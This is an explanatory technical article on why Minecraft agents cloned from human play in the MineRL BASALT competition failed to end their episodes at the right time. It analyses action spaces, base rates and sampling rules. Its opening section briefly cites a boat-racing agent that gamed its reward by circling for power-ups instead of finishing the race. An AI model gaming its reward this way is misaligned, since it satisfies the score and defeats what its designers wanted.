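# Why Minecraft agents cloned from human play failed to signal task completion in the BASALT competition

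## What did an agent have to do to finish a BASALT task?

Researchers from UC Berkeley, OpenAI, Carnegie Mellon University and elsewhere organised the MineRL BASALT competition, a contest for AI agents that play the video game Minecraft, at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2021 and 2022. BASALT is short for Benchmark for Agents that Solve Almost-Lifelike Tasks, and MineRL is the software package that lets a program play the game. The organisers described four tasks in plain English, such as building a waterfall and taking a picture of it, and released recordings of people doing them. Teams then built an agent for each task. The agent had to complete the task and then take a particular action to end its attempt. The most direct way to build such an agent was to train it to copy the recorded players, but some agents trained this way did not take the final action at all, and others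 took it too early.

In reinforcement learning, the usual way to train a game-playing agent, a programmer writes code called a reward function that scores what the agent does. BASALT deliberately had no reward function. In *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021) argued that hand-written rewards tend to miss what their designers want. They cited an agent in a boat-racing game that raised its score by circling forever to collect power-ups instead of finishing the race. They wanted tasks for which nobody could write a good reward function. In *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022) described the tasks as resting on high-level concepts that a program cannot easily identify. For example, it is much harder to write code that determines whether a waterfall is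 beautiful, or whether a new house matches the style of the village around it, than code that counts blocks of water.

The rules also barred participants from extracting anything from the Minecraft simulator beyond what the environment gave the agent, even during training. AIcrowd, which hosted the competition, gave the distance to a tree and the list of blocks surrounding the agent as examples of forbidden information. So a team could not, even as a partial check, look up whether a closed ring of fence posts stood around two cows. Any test for completion had to use the image on the screen and, in 2021, a list of what the agent was carrying. People scored the agents by watching videos of two attempting the same task and picking the better one.

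### The four tasks

An episode is one attempt at a task. It starts when the agent appears in the world and lasts until the agent ends it, dies or reaches the time limit. Minecraft advances 20 steps a second, and the agent chooses an action at every step. MineRL lists the 2022 time limits in steps. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) reprints the task texts that participants saw, which give the same limits in minutes.

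| Task | What the agent had to do | Limit in 2022 | What ending the episode meant |
|---|---|---|---|
| FindCave | Start on a plain and find a cave, without digging down from the surface | 3,600 steps (3 minutes) | The agent is inside a cave |
| MakeWaterfall | Start in the mountains with a water bucket, make a beautiful waterfall, move to a good viewpoint | 6,000 steps (5 minutes) | The agent takes the picture |
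| CreateVillageAnimalPen | Build a pen with a gate beside a village house and get at least two animals of one kind into it, without harming the village | 6,000 steps (5 minutes) | The pen is finished, with the animals in it |
| BuildVillageHouse | Build a house in the style of the village, without harming the village, then turn slowly to show the walls and roof | 14,400 steps (12 minutes) | The house and the tour are finished |

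Ending the episode served different purposes in different tasks. Minecraft has no camera, so in MakeWaterfall the organisers treated the state of the game when the agent ended the episode as its photograph (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023, *BEDD*). An agent could therefore make a fine waterfall and still spoil the result by ending the episode while facing a rock wall. In FindCave, the instruction was to end the episode inside the cave, so an agent that walked into a cave, came out again and ended the episode in a meadow had not followed the instruction.

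In the pen and house tasks, ending the episode changed nothing in the world and served only to signal that the work was over. The agent had to decide for itself when to do this, because the game gives no sign that a pen or a house is complete.

### The end action in 2021 and 2022

In 2021 the agent ended its episode by throwing a snowball. The 2021 edition of MineRL's *General Information* describes the throw for each task: the agent was to throw the snowball once inside a cave, to take the picture of the waterfall, to end the episode in the pen task, and after the tour of the house. Every starting inventory held one snowball, and in FindCave the agent carried nothing else. The agent could throw it at any time, even in the first seconds of the episode.

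To end an attempt, the agent had to throw a snowball, which meant holding it and triggering the "use" action. The agent could select the snowball with an "equip" action. The effect of "use" depended on the item in hand, so the same action poured water from a water bucket or placed a fence post. An agent that had learned to press "use" often, as a builder must, would end the attempt by accident if it did so while holding the snowball.

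The 2022 edition came with a new version of the simulator, which AIcrowd's *Welcome to NeurIPS 2022* (2022) described as having human-level observations and actions: agents now worked with the screen, the keyboard and the mouse much as a person does. The snowball disappeared from the starting inventories and the ESC key took over its job. According to the 2022 edition of MineRL's *General Information*, an action consisted of a camera movement and 23 on/off switches, among them "forward", "jump", "attack", "use" and "ESC". Setting "ESC" to 1 for a single step ended a BASALT episode. In environments without that rule, the switch did nothing. (An appendix to *BEDD* still describes the snowball, apparently a leftover from 2021.)

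Ending an episode with "ESC" in 2022 was mechanically simpler than using a snowball in 2021, because the agent no longer had to find and hold an item. But the change also removed a small safeguard, since a stray "use" had ended the episode only if the agent was holding the snowball, while any stray "ESC" ended it.

The people who recorded the 2022 demonstrations ended a task slightly differently from the agents. Their instructions, which Milani and colleagues reproduce in *BEDD*, told them to open the game's main menu and choose "Save and Quit to Title" when they were done, so the recording of a completed task ends with a press of ESC. But players also press ESC to close the inventory window, so Milani and colleagues separated episodes by looking for ESC presses made while no inventory window was open. An agent that copied players by pressing ESC to close its inventory would have ended its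 attempt partway through the task.

### What a cloned agent learns from

Behavioural cloning means training a policy by supervised learning to predict the action a human took in each recorded situation. The policy is a function, here a neural network, that maps what the agent sees to a probability for each possible action. Write $o_t$ for the image at frame $t$, $a_t$ for the human's action at that frame, and $\pi_\theta$ for a policy with adjustable weights $\theta$. For a recording of $T$ frames, training searches for the weights that make this loss as small as possible:

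$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_1, \dots, o_t)$$

Each frame adds to the sum the negative logarithm of the probability the policy gave to the human's action. If that probability was 0.9, the frame adds about 0.11 (with natural logarithms). If it was 0.001, the frame adds about 6.9. The sum is zero only if the policy gives every human action a probability of 1. The organisers supplied a behavioural cloning baseline in both years. The 2021 version was simpler than the formula because it had no memory and predicted $a_t$ from the current image $o_t$ alone.

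The 2022 baseline started from VPT, a Minecraft model that OpenAI trained by behavioural cloning on about 70,000 hours of online gameplay video (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022, *Video PreTraining (VPT)*). A second network inferred which keys and mouse movements had produced each frame. The organisers then trained VPT further, again by behavioural cloning, on the demonstrations of the four BASALT tasks.

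One waterfall recording shows what this method has to work with. The average MakeWaterfall demonstration in *BEDD* lasts 84 seconds, which at 20 frames a second makes 1,680 frames. Suppose that the player spends 50 seconds climbing to a ledge, 2 seconds pouring the water, and the remaining time walking away and turning to frame the view, before pressing ESC. (The split is invented for illustration; the total is the real average.) The learner then receives:

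- 1,000 frames of climbing, with labels such as "forward", "jump" and small camera movements;
- 40 frames around the pouring of the water, some of them with the label "use";
- 639 frames of walking off and looking back, with much the same labels as the climb;
- 1 frame with the label "ESC".

The labels in this list record which keys the player pressed, but not what the player knew when pressing them, such as that the waterfall now existed or that the picture was well framed. For 639 frames after the water starts to fall, the correct label for ESC is still "off" because the player has not yet reached the viewpoint. The policy has to distinguish frame 1,680 from the frames just before it using only the images, which may look almost identical.

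The loss also has no separate term for finishing the task. It adds up 1,680 terms, and the term for the last frame follows the same rule as the term for any step up the hill. The last frame can still matter to the learner, because a policy that gives ESC a probability of 0.001 there adds 6.9 to the loss, as much as about 66 movement frames predicted with probability 0.9. But the formula doesn't account for the fact that a wrong step forward wastes a twentieth of a second, while a wrong ESC ends the episode early.

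### Missed and premature endings

A BASALT episode ended when the agent used the end action, died, or ran out of time. Milani and colleagues sort the human recordings in *BEDD* the same way. An episode counts as a success if it ends with the player pressing ESC. Without that press, an episode length at or slightly above the limit suggests that time ran out, and a shorter one suggests that the player died.

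It is reasonable to treat the key press as proof of success for paid players who had read the instructions, but not for agents, because an agent can press ESC in an empty field. Judging an agent's ending requires checking both whether it used the end action and whether the task was done at that moment. An agent can err by pressing ESC before the task is done, or by finishing the task and not pressing ESC.

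A missed ending occurs when the agent completes the task but does not use the end action. For example, it may shut the animals in the pen and then wander until the time limit, perhaps reopening the gate. In MakeWaterfall, a missed ending also means that the agent never chose its picture, so the last image in the video is whatever was in view when the episode stopped.

An agent ends prematurely when it uses the end action before the task is done. The clearest case is an agent that stops before it has built anything. An agent that makes a waterfall but ends the episode without moving to a viewpoint has also ended prematurely under the terms of the task. In their retrospective on 2021, Shah and colleagues report that team obsidian's agent, which took second place that year, tended to end early.

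An agent that never finds a cave and runs into the three-minute limit has failed the task, but it has neither missed an ending nor ended too early, because it had no completion to signal. The number of episodes without an end action includes such failures, so it is only an upper bound on missed endings. Episodes with an end action include both correct and premature endings. Somebody has to watch the videos to tell these cases apart, which is also why the competition needed human judges.

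Human players made both errors too, though rarely. Milani and colleagues list a FindCave recording that ends after less than two seconds because the player pressed ESC, probably by accident, and a MakeWaterfall recording in which the player completes the waterfall and then stares at it for three minutes until time runs out. In 67 FindCave recordings, the player found a cave, explored it, left and looked for others without ever ending the episode. A policy that copies these recordings is trained on these mistakes too. AIcrowd also warned that some of the 2021 demonstrations ran longer than the time the agent would have. In those demonstrations, the human throws the snowball at a point that an agent working at the same pace could never reach.

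An agent that misses the right moment to stop can still stop a second later. In the pen or house task, the delay usually does little harm as long as the agent leaves its work alone. But an agent that stops too early cannot correct the mistake, because the episode ends the first time it chooses to stop. In a five-minute task, it has to choose whether to continue or stop at each of up to 6,000 steps.

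## Could cloned agents end their episodes at all, and how often did they?

A policy can choose only among the actions in its output. If these don't include the end action, the agent plays on until it dies or time runs out, however well it does the task. Its failure to stop is then not evidence of whether it could have learned when to stop. The organisers' 2022 baseline almost certainly lacked the end action. In 2021, at least one leading agent could end its episodes and tended to do so too early. Nobody appears to have published a count of how often any agent ended its episodes.

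### VPT had no output for ESC

The 2022 baseline took its actions from VPT, which has 20 on/off actions: forward, back, left, right, jump, sneak, sprint, attack, use, drop, inventory, and the nine keys that select a slot in the hotbar, the row of items at the bottom of the screen. According to MineRL's list, the 2022 simulator accepts these 20 and three more, "pickItem", "swapHands" and "ESC".

VPT does not decide about each key separately. It chooses one combination of keys from a fixed list, which OpenAI kept short by leaving out combinations that achieve nothing in the game, such as walking forward and backward at once. The length of the list is:

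$$3^3 \times 10 \times 2^4 \times 2 + 1 = 8641$$

The factor $3^3$ covers three pairs of opposed keys (forward and back, left and right, sprint and sneak), each with three options: one key, the other, or neither. The 10 stands for the nine hotbar keys or none of them, and $2^4$ for use, drop, attack and jump, each on or off. The next 2 stands for whether the mouse moves, and a separate output sets the movement itself. The final 1 is the inventory key, which VPT always presses alone. (The total also appears in print as 8,461, with two digits swapped.)

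None of the 8,641 combinations includes ESC, so VPT gives the end action zero probability. The agent therefore cannot choose ESC, whether it always takes the most probable action (greedy choice) or draws one at random according to the probabilities (sampling).

OpenAI did not need ESC in its experiments. A timer ended each episode, after 60 minutes for the cloned models, and an agent that died reappeared near its starting point and continued. The network that inferred key presses from online videos used the same list of keys, so VPT's training videos had no ESC labels.

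The organisers could have added an ESC output when further training VPT on the BASALT recordings, but the instructions for the code suggest they did not. According to kandi's *basalt-2022-behavioural-cloning-baseline*, a directory entry for the baseline's code, users had to download two files for the smallest VPT model, one defining the network and one holding its weights. Baker and colleagues describe a fine-tuning script for VPT that reads the same two files and writes only new weights for running the agent. This procedure does not change the network's structure, including its list of outputs.

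The baseline probably kept VPT's outputs and could not press ESC. In their retrospective on 2022, Milani and colleagues describe it simply as VPT fine-tuned with behavioural cloning on the collected recordings. Anssi Kanervisto, one of the BASALT organisers, also helped prepare the released VPT code so that teams could use it in the competition. The baseline could still differ from Baker and colleagues' script, which they call a rough demonstration, because it had its own code repository.

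The program that passes an agent's choices to Minecraft can still set a switch that the policy has no output for. In MineRL's *Hello World*, a tutorial for building a first agent, the agent picks a random value for every switch, and the program then sets ESC to 0 before each step, with a comment that ESC would end the episode. Without that override, the agent would have a 50% chance of pressing ESC at each step. It would last two steps on average, or a tenth of a second, and would have less than one chance in a million of still playing after one second.

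Disabling ESC does not hurt the tutorial's agent, which has no task to complete. A cloned agent with ESC disabled could build a perfect animal pen but could not end the episode, which would run until the five minutes were over.

The missing output can also remove the ending from the training data. If a player's last recorded frame contains only a press of ESC, it contains no action once translated into VPT's list. OpenAI removed frames without any action from VPT's training data because early versions of the model often did nothing in more than 95% of frames, against 35% for human players. Milani and colleagues also remove them in the training example released with *BEDD*. A team that translated the recordings this way and then dropped the empty frames would have trained its policy on thousands of completed tasks with no examples of ending an episode.

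A 2022 baseline episode that runs to the time limit is therefore not evidence about imitation learning. Behavioural cloning may well learn endings poorly, but testing this requires a policy that can output the end action.

### Other ways of using VPT

Other 2022 teams also built on VPT, and whether their agents could end an episode depended on which part of VPT they used. GoUp, the winning team, used a fine-tuned VPT to move the agent around and controlled the rest with a state machine, a hand-written program that decides which subtask comes next. The learned policy in such a system does not need an end action, because the program can end the episode.

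The third-placed team, voggite, discarded VPT's output. It ran the recordings through VPT once, stored the network's embedding (its internal numerical summary) of each moment, and trained a small new policy to predict actions from these embeddings. The designer of a new policy also chooses its list of actions, so voggite could have included ESC. The *BEDD* training example, which also takes VPT's embeddings as input, allows the same choice.

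UniTeam's second-place agent searched the recordings for the moment whose embedding was closest to the current one and copied what the player did next, instead of using a policy trained to predict actions. It searched again when the two situations had drifted too far apart, or after at most 128 steps (about 6.4 seconds at 20 steps a second). If the copied stretch reached the end of a recording, and the team had kept the ESC label, the agent would copy the end action too. Whether it did so at a sensible moment would depend entirely on how well the search had matched the two situations.

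### Throwing the snowball in 2021

Teams in 2021 usually wrote a shorter list of permitted actions for their policies instead of giving them the full set of controls. An agent whose list had no way to select the snowball could not deliberately throw it.

The organisers' 2021 baseline was a small model, which AIcrowd invited participants to train "in a couple of hours". The best evidence on whether it could end its episodes is indirect. Shah and colleagues report that team obsidian based its action list roughly on one of the provided baselines and adapted it to each task so that the agent could use that task's items. Obsidian's agent could end its episodes, so the baseline's list may have included the snowball throw, but obsidian may also have added it. The baseline's scores don't show whether it could throw the snowball, because judges compared whole videos.

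NotYourRL, which finished third, removed sneaking, sprinting and impossible combinations of actions, and let its agent choose one action from each of several groups. One group was for items, so the agent could probably still select the snowball. KAIROS, the winner, designed its learned navigation policy so that it could not end an episode. The team removed everything except movement from the recordings before training the policy, and in FindCave a script threw the snowball to end the episode.

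### Which presses of ESC were endings?

One team added ESC to its policy's outputs in 2022. It then had to decide which ESC presses in the recordings to count as endings, because players also used the key to close the inventory. ESC can also pause the game, and Baker and colleagues told players in an earlier house-building project that they could pause through the menu. There is no record of whether the BASALT players paused, but a pause would look exactly like an ending until the player resumed.

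The confusion with the inventory window probably matters most in BuildVillageHouse. MineRL lists no starting items for FindCave, four kinds for MakeWaterfall and five for CreateVillageAnimalPen. These fit in the nine-slot hotbar, so the player can reach them without opening a window. In BuildVillageHouse the player starts with 30 kinds of item and may need to turn logs into planks or doors, so the inventory window is hard to avoid.

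A team could avoid teaching its policy to end the episode this way by relabelling the presses that closed the window as "inventory", an action that also closes the window but does not end the episode.

To do this, a team has to know whether a window was open. Baker and colleagues show a sample frame from OpenAI's recordings with a true-or-false entry for this, "isGuiOpen" (GUI stands for graphical user interface). For the competition, however, they removed information from the BASALT files that the rules barred participants from using, and planned to release the full files afterwards. They do not list which entries they removed. Even without the entry, a team could have recognised an open window from the image, since the inventory covers much of the screen.

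The dataset's makers also needed to find the endings because their recording software cut long recordings into five-minute files, so one attempt at a house could fill three files. The released dataset has 13,928 files for 13,128 episodes, and 621 of the 800 additional files come from the house task. Milani and colleagues could not rely on file names, because different episodes sometimes shared an identifier, or on length, because some episodes finished at exactly five minutes.

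They settled on a rule that joined two files into one episode if the first was exactly five minutes long and contained no press of ESC while every window was closed, and if both files had the same identifier in their names. They then inspected the first frames of all the videos by hand and found an error rate below 1% in joining files into episodes. This rate does not measure how often a press of ESC marked a properly completed task.

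With the episodes separated, it is possible to count how many of them the human players ended themselves:

| Task | Recorded episodes | Ended by the player |
|---|---|---|
| FindCave | 5,466 | 93% |
| MakeWaterfall | 4,176 | 98% |
| CreateVillageAnimalPen | 2,708 | 95% |
| BuildVillageHouse | 778 | 92% |
| All tasks | 13,128 | 95% |

This comes to roughly 12,500 endings. The 67 FindCave recordings in which the player found a cave and kept exploring are about one in six of the FindCave episodes that the player did not end. All 67 files carry the same three-word pseudonym. OpenAI's recording system gave each player such a name, so one person who had misunderstood the instructions probably made all of them. The other players seem to have had little trouble with the end action.

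### How often did the agents end their episodes?

No comparable figures seem to exist for the agents. The most specific published remark is about team obsidian's agent, which tended to end episodes early. The team reduced this tendency by requiring a minimum confidence. Shah and colleagues do not report how often the early endings occurred. They do report that the agent learned to stay near its waterfall and end the task there, so it did not always stop too soon.

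The remarks cover few of the agents that took part. In 2022 alone, 63 teams made 504 submissions, but the main text of the retrospective describes the methods of only five. Milani and colleagues link to example videos of these teams' agents. These videos can show that an agent could end an episode, but a few examples cannot establish how often it did.

The best source for a count is *BEDD*'s Evaluation Dataset, which contains the human judgements from 2022. It has 3,049 comparisons between 17 players: the agents of the top 13 teams, the cloned baseline, a random agent and two human experts. Each entry gives the two players' names, the videos the judge watched and the judge's answers.

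The judges' answers alone are not enough to count how many episodes the agents ended. In FindCave, the judges had to say whether each player found and entered a cave. An agent that ended its episode inside the cave would earn a "yes", and so would one that walked out again and spent two minutes in a field. The judges also explained their choices in about 114,000 words of comments, some of which describe idle agents. One FindCave judge wrote that the player on the left "went AFK" (away from keyboard). That agent may have reached a cave and failed to end the episode, or it may have become stuck before it found one.

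The length of the videos would be more useful. If a video stops before the task's time limit, the agent either used the end action or died, and the health bar in the last few seconds should usually show which. The benchmark has 11 test worlds for each of the four tasks, so one video per player and world makes 748 videos, few enough for one person to check.

This check would also test the claim about the 2022 baseline. If the baseline had no ESC output and no added rule for ending episodes, all of its videos should run to the time limit or end with the agent's death. A single video that stopped early with the agent alive would be strong evidence that the organisers had given it some way to end the episode.

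Length would not distinguish premature endings from correct ones, though. In one human FindCave recording, the player found a cave and pressed ESC in less than three seconds. That was a good attempt, but it lasted hardly longer than the recording that a player probably ended by accident.

The table below lists the agents whose construction or behaviour gives some indication of whether they could end an episode. "No report" means that the organisers' accounts of the method do not include how often the agent ended an episode.

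| Agent | Could the learned part end an episode? | Reported behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers' baseline, 2021 | Possibly; the evidence for its action list is indirect | No report |
| KAIROS, 2021 | No; the team trained it on movement only | In FindCave, a script threw the snowball |
| obsidian, 2021 | Yes | Tended to end early, but learned to end near its waterfall |
| NotYourRL, 2021 | Probably; it could choose between items | No report |
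| Organisers' baseline, 2022 | Almost certainly not; VPT has no ESC output | No report |
| GoUp, 2022 | Not needed; a state machine controlled the sequence of subtasks | No report |
| UniTeam, 2022 | Yes, if the team kept ESC among the actions it copied | No report |
| voggite, 2022 | Yes, if the team gave its new policy an ESC output | No report |
| Human players, 2022 recordings | Yes (for comparison) | Ended 95% of 13,128 episodes |

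## Does the rarity of the end action in the demonstrations explain the failure?

A common explanation for a cloned agent's trouble with an action is that the recordings contain too little of it. On AIcrowd's competition page, the 2021 organisers gave this explanation for a related failure, in which their waterfall baseline wandered through the mountains without making a waterfall. They wrote that players in the recordings spend most of their time finding their way through the hills and only a tiny fraction creating a waterfall. The same reasoning applies to the end action, which a player uses at most once per recording.

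The 2022 recordings are large enough to test quantitatively whether rarity explains the failure. Rarity matters, but its effect depends on how the agent chooses actions from its predicted probabilities. An agent that has learned only how often the end action occurs will never end an episode if it always takes the most probable action. If it instead samples actions according to their probabilities, it will end nearly all episodes, most of them too early.

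### How rare was the end action?

The base rate of the end action is the share of all recorded frames in which the player used it. It follows from two figures that Milani and colleagues give for each task in *BEDD*: the average length of an episode and the share of episodes that the player ended. Players ended 93% of FindCave episodes, which last 60 seconds (1,200 frames) on average. A hundred episodes therefore contain 120,000 frames and 93 endings, or one ending in about 1,290 frames.

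The same calculation gives one frame in 1,710 for MakeWaterfall (84 seconds, 98% ended), one in 2,510 for CreateVillageAnimalPen (119 seconds, 95%) and one in 8,500 for BuildVillageHouse (391 seconds, 92%). These rates exclude ESC presses that only closed an inventory window, and are based on one frame per ending. If the key stayed down for two frames, all four rates would double.

The retrospective by Milani and colleagues mentions over 600 hours of demonstrations in the 2022 data, while *BEDD* counts 361. The smaller figure fits the other numbers in *BEDD*, since 26 million frames at 20 a second come to 361 hours. Neither paper explains the difference. If the missing recordings resembled the others, they would not change the base rates, which depend on the length of a typical episode rather than the number of episodes.

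More recordings give a network more examples of what a finished task looks like, but they also add frames in which the player carries on, so the base rate of endings stays the same. The 2022 data contain about 4,090 endings for the waterfall task and 720 for the house task. In 2021 AIcrowd offered 40 to 80 demonstrations per task, so a policy could train on at most 80 endings for each.

### What a policy learns if it cannot tell situations apart

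Imagine a policy that has an output for ESC but cannot distinguish one situation from another. It has to give ESC the same probability $q$ in every frame. If the recordings contain $N$ frames and $K$ endings, the part of the training loss that concerns ESC is:

$$L(q) = -K \log q - (N-K)\log(1-q)$$

The first term penalises a low $q$ in the frames where the player ended the episode, and the second penalises a high $q$ in all the others. The derivative is zero at $q = K/N$, so the loss is smallest when the policy gives ESC a probability equal to its base rate.

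For the waterfall, that is one in 1,710, and the loss is about 8.4 per ending. The loss would be 9.4 if the policy gave ESC a probability of one in 10,000, and 21.8 if it gave ESC one in 100. Training therefore pushes this "blind" policy towards giving ESC a small probability in every frame, including the first.

If the blind policy always picks the most probable action, it never ends an episode, even when the task is complete. If ESC has its own on/off output, the odds are 1,710 to 1 in favor of "off". If the policy picks from a single list of key combinations, ESC is less probable than any common action, such as walking forward.

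Under sampling, the agent has a small chance of ending at every step. With a base rate $p$ and a time limit of $T$ steps, the probability that it never ends is:

$$P(\text{no ending}) = (1-p)^T$$

For the waterfall task, $T$ is 6,000, and the chance that an episode is still running after that many steps is about 3%. Half of the episodes end within roughly $\ln 2 / p$ steps, which is 1,188 steps or 59 seconds.

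| Task | Average recording | Base rate of the end action | Blind agent under sampling: reaches the time limit | Half of its episodes are over by | It ends before the length of an average recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FindCave | 1,200 frames | 1 in 1,290 | 6% | 45 seconds | 61% |
| MakeWaterfall | 1,680 frames | 1 in 1,710 | 3% | 59 seconds | 62% |
| CreateVillageAnimalPen | 2,380 frames | 1 in 2,510 | 9% | 87 seconds | 61% |
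| BuildVillageHouse | 7,820 frames | 1 in 8,500 | 18% | 295 seconds | 60% |

These figures assume that the agent draws a new action 20 times a second, that it doesn't die, and that training gave every frame equal weight. If the blind agent always took its most likely action instead, it would reach the time limit in every episode of all four tasks.

The last column hardly varies, although the end action is more than six times as rare in the house task as in the cave task. An agent building a house is less likely to stop at each step, but it needs more steps. The two effects almost cancel, so a rarer end action does not by itself make a sampling agent less likely to stop too soon.

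In the invented waterfall recording from earlier, the player climbs for 50 seconds, pours water for 2 seconds and walks to a viewpoint for 32 seconds. If the blind agent could do all of this at the same pace, it would end 45% of its episodes before it finished pouring the water and another 17% before it reached the viewpoint. It would end about 35% at some random time after reaching the viewpoint, and it would run out of time in the remaining 3%.

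This agent's episodes would still last about as long as the human players' on average, at 83 seconds against 84 for waterfalls and 61 against 60 for caves. Milani and colleagues suggest comparing an agent's episode length with the human average as a rough sign of quality, but they warn that a similar length proves nothing, and the blind agent is an example. The distribution of episode lengths would be more revealing, because a blind agent making waterfalls would end about 11% of the episodes still running in every ten-second interval, from the start to the time limit.

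### Which choice rule did the agents use?

The rarity of the end action could predict either missed or premature endings, depending on how the agent chooses actions. Neither AIcrowd's description of the 2021 baseline nor the retrospective on 2022 specifies whether the organisers' baselines used greedy choice or sampling. The choice method probably made no difference for the 2022 baseline, since VPT has no output for ESC.

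It would have made a difference in 2021. AIcrowd lists only one change to the baseline's actions, which converted camera movement into fixed steps, so the baseline probably kept the "equip" and "use" actions that an agent needed to throw the snowball.

Throwing the snowball took two actions with very different frequencies, so the base rates above do not apply to it directly. Players had little reason to select the snowball before the end, but they pressed "use" often while building. In the 2022 recordings, Milani and colleagues count around 180 right-clicks, which trigger "use", in a typical house episode, and between 20 and 40 in a waterfall or pen episode. If players clicked about as often in 2021, a blind policy in the house task would press "use" in roughly one frame in 43. A sampling agent would then throw the snowball about two seconds after selecting it, on average, unless it switched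 to another item first. A greedy blind agent would never select the snowball.

Team obsidian's early endings resemble the sampling case, since a blind greedy agent would not have ended its episodes at all. But Shah and colleagues do not report how obsidian's agent chose its actions, and the team did not use plain behavioural cloning. Its method, IQ-Learn, learns a value for each action from the demonstrations and from the agent's own practice in the game, so the agent's probability of ending need not settle at the base rate. Obsidian's agent also learned to end near its waterfall, which a blind policy could not have done.

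### Rare actions that a cloned agent did learn

Real policies can tell many situations apart, and an earlier Minecraft competition shows that they can learn very rare actions. *Playing Minecraft with Behavioural Cloning* (Kanervisto, Karttunen and Hautamäki, 2020) describes a cloned agent entered in the 2019 MineRL competition, where agents had to gather materials and craft a series of tools to obtain a diamond. The agent came fifth of the ten finalists.

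The agent made ten separate decisions every fifth of a second, such as whether to attack, what to craft and what to place. Most of the important options were rare. In the recordings, players crafted nothing by hand in 99.93% of samples and placed nothing in 99.52%. Kanervisto and colleagues expected the agent to favour common options over rare ones, as classifiers trained on unbalanced data often do.

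To check whether rarity explains the failure, researchers let three trained agents play 20 games and looked at the moments when the agent had the materials for a given action. At those moments, the policy's probability of crafting a wooden pickaxe was consistently above 50%, although players did this in only 0.01% of samples, which is rarer than the end action in any of the BASALT tasks.

The agent did less well with other actions. The probabilities of crafting and of placing a crafting table (a block needed to make most tools) were below 60% in 99% of cases. From watching the games, Kanervisto and colleagues judged that the agent reliably made the table but rarely put it down, even when it needed the table to continue. Yet players chose each "place" option at least as often as they crafted a wooden pickaxe. When the team replaced the learned crafting decisions with hand-written ones, the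 three agents' scores rose by 30%, 37% and 92%.

So frequency did not determine which actions the agent learned. One likely reason is that the policy received the inventory as numbers that were connected directly to its outputs. The right moment to craft a pickaxe is easy to read from a count of wood and sticks. A 2022 BASALT agent saw only the screen, where no number indicates that a waterfall is finished.

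Mistakes also did little harm in the diamond task. An agent that tries to craft something without the materials loses a fifth of a second and can try again, and one that crafts with a probability of 50% will usually succeed within a few attempts. An agent that presses ESC at the wrong moment can't try again, because ESC ends the episode.

### How much evidence does a rare ending require?

Rarity sets the amount of evidence that a policy needs before it should expect an ending. For a policy that has learned the recordings perfectly, the odds of an ending given the current image $o$ are:

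$$\frac{P(\text{end} \mid o)}{P(\text{continue} \mid o)} = \frac{P(o \mid \text{end})}{P(o \mid \text{continue})} \times \frac{p}{1-p}$$

The last fraction is the base rate written as odds, about 1 to 1,710 for the waterfall. The probability of ESC exceeds 50% only if the image is more than 1,710 times as common at endings as at other moments. For the house, it must be about 8,500 times as common.

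Even a policy that recognises a finished task can fail to press ESC. Suppose that every player looks at the finished waterfall for two seconds before pressing ESC, that these 40 frames look the same, and that no other frame resembles them. The player pressed ESC in one of the 40 frames, so the correct probability for this view is 2.5%. If some other action, or doing nothing, was more likely, a greedy agent would stand in front of its waterfall until time ran out. A sampling agent would press ESC after two seconds on average, as the players did.

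Sampling makes it easier for an agent to end the task once it has finished, but harder to avoid ending it too early. To have a 90% chance of getting through the 1,680 frames of an average waterfall recording without an accidental ending, an agent needs an ESC probability of no more than about one in 16,000 at each step, roughly a ninth of the base rate. To end within about a second of finishing, it needs to raise that probability to one in 20, an 800-fold increase. A sampling agent therefore also has to distinguish sharply between a finished task and an unfinished one.

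### Can a team make endings less rare?

Deleting frames in which the player pressed nothing and did not move the mouse is a simple way to raise the base rate of the end action. Shah and colleagues report that team obsidian did this, and the *BEDD* training example does it too. If idle frames made up 35% of the BASALT recordings, as they did in OpenAI's earlier gameplay data, deleting them would raise the rate for the waterfall task from one frame in 1,710 to about one in 1,110.

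This doesn't help a blind agent. Under sampling, half of its waterfall episodes would end within 39 seconds instead of 59. But an average recording would also shrink from 84 seconds to 55, and the agent would work faster because it would have no examples of standing still, so it would end at the same point in its work as before. Under greedy choice, the end action's probability of one in 1,110 would still be far too low for the agent to choose it.

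Deleting idle frames has a larger effect on a policy that recognises the finished task. In the example with the two-second look, 39 of the 40 frames contain no input. If a team deletes them and keeps the frame with the ESC press, the view of the finished waterfall appears in the data only with ESC. The correct probability of ESC for that view rises from 2.5% to nearly 100%, and even a greedy agent would end the episode.

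However, deleting idle frames might remove a useful clue for a policy with a memory, because two seconds without input in front of a waterfall suggest that the player has finished. A player who turns the camera slowly before ending leaves no idle frames to delete, so the ending remains hard to separate from the frames before it. Neither obsidian's results nor *BEDD* includes a comparison of the same agent trained with and without idle frames, so the net effect on endings is unknown.

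Another option is to give rare actions more weight in the loss, as the 2022 team voggite did. If each ending counts $w$ times, the best constant probability for a blind policy becomes:

$$q = \frac{wK}{wK + N - K}$$

With $w = 10$, the waterfall rate rises to about one in 172, and a sampling agent ends half of its episodes within six seconds. A weight of about 1,710 makes endings and all other frames count equally in total, so $q$ reaches one half and a sampling agent lasts two steps on average. Above this weight, a greedy agent switches from never ending to ending on its first step. No weight makes a blind agent end at the right time, because the weight raises the probability of ending by the same amount in every frame.

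Reweighting can help a policy that already has some ability to recognise the end of a task, because the policy then needs less evidence to choose ESC. It also makes the policy more likely to end early when an unfinished task looks finished. In the 2019 competition, Kanervisto and colleagues tried giving rarer actions more weight and discarding samples that contained only common actions. Neither method improved their results, though they measured the agent's overall score, and the agent had no end action to learn.

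They did keep a milder correction called label smoothing, which replaces the labels "yes" and "no" with slightly less certain values. They used it partly because they expected a bias towards common actions, and found that it improved performance. But label smoothing could be harmful for an end action when the agent samples its actions. With their smoothing constant of 0.005, the usual form of the method would train an on/off ESC output towards 0.0025 even in frames where the player did not press the key. A blind policy for the waterfall task would then press ESC with a probability of about one in 325 in each frame, and half of its episodes would end within about 11 seconds.

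### Recordings in which the player did not end the episode

Some recordings teach a policy not to end when the task is done. In 67 of them, one FindCave player kept exploring after finding a cave. In another, a MakeWaterfall player stared at the finished waterfall, and Milani and colleagues note that there are several similar recordings.

The base rates already include these frames, and removing them would hardly change the result for a blind policy. If all 67 cave recordings ran for the full three minutes, they would make up just under 4% of the FindCave frames. Without them, the base rate would rise from one in 1,290 to about one in 1,240.

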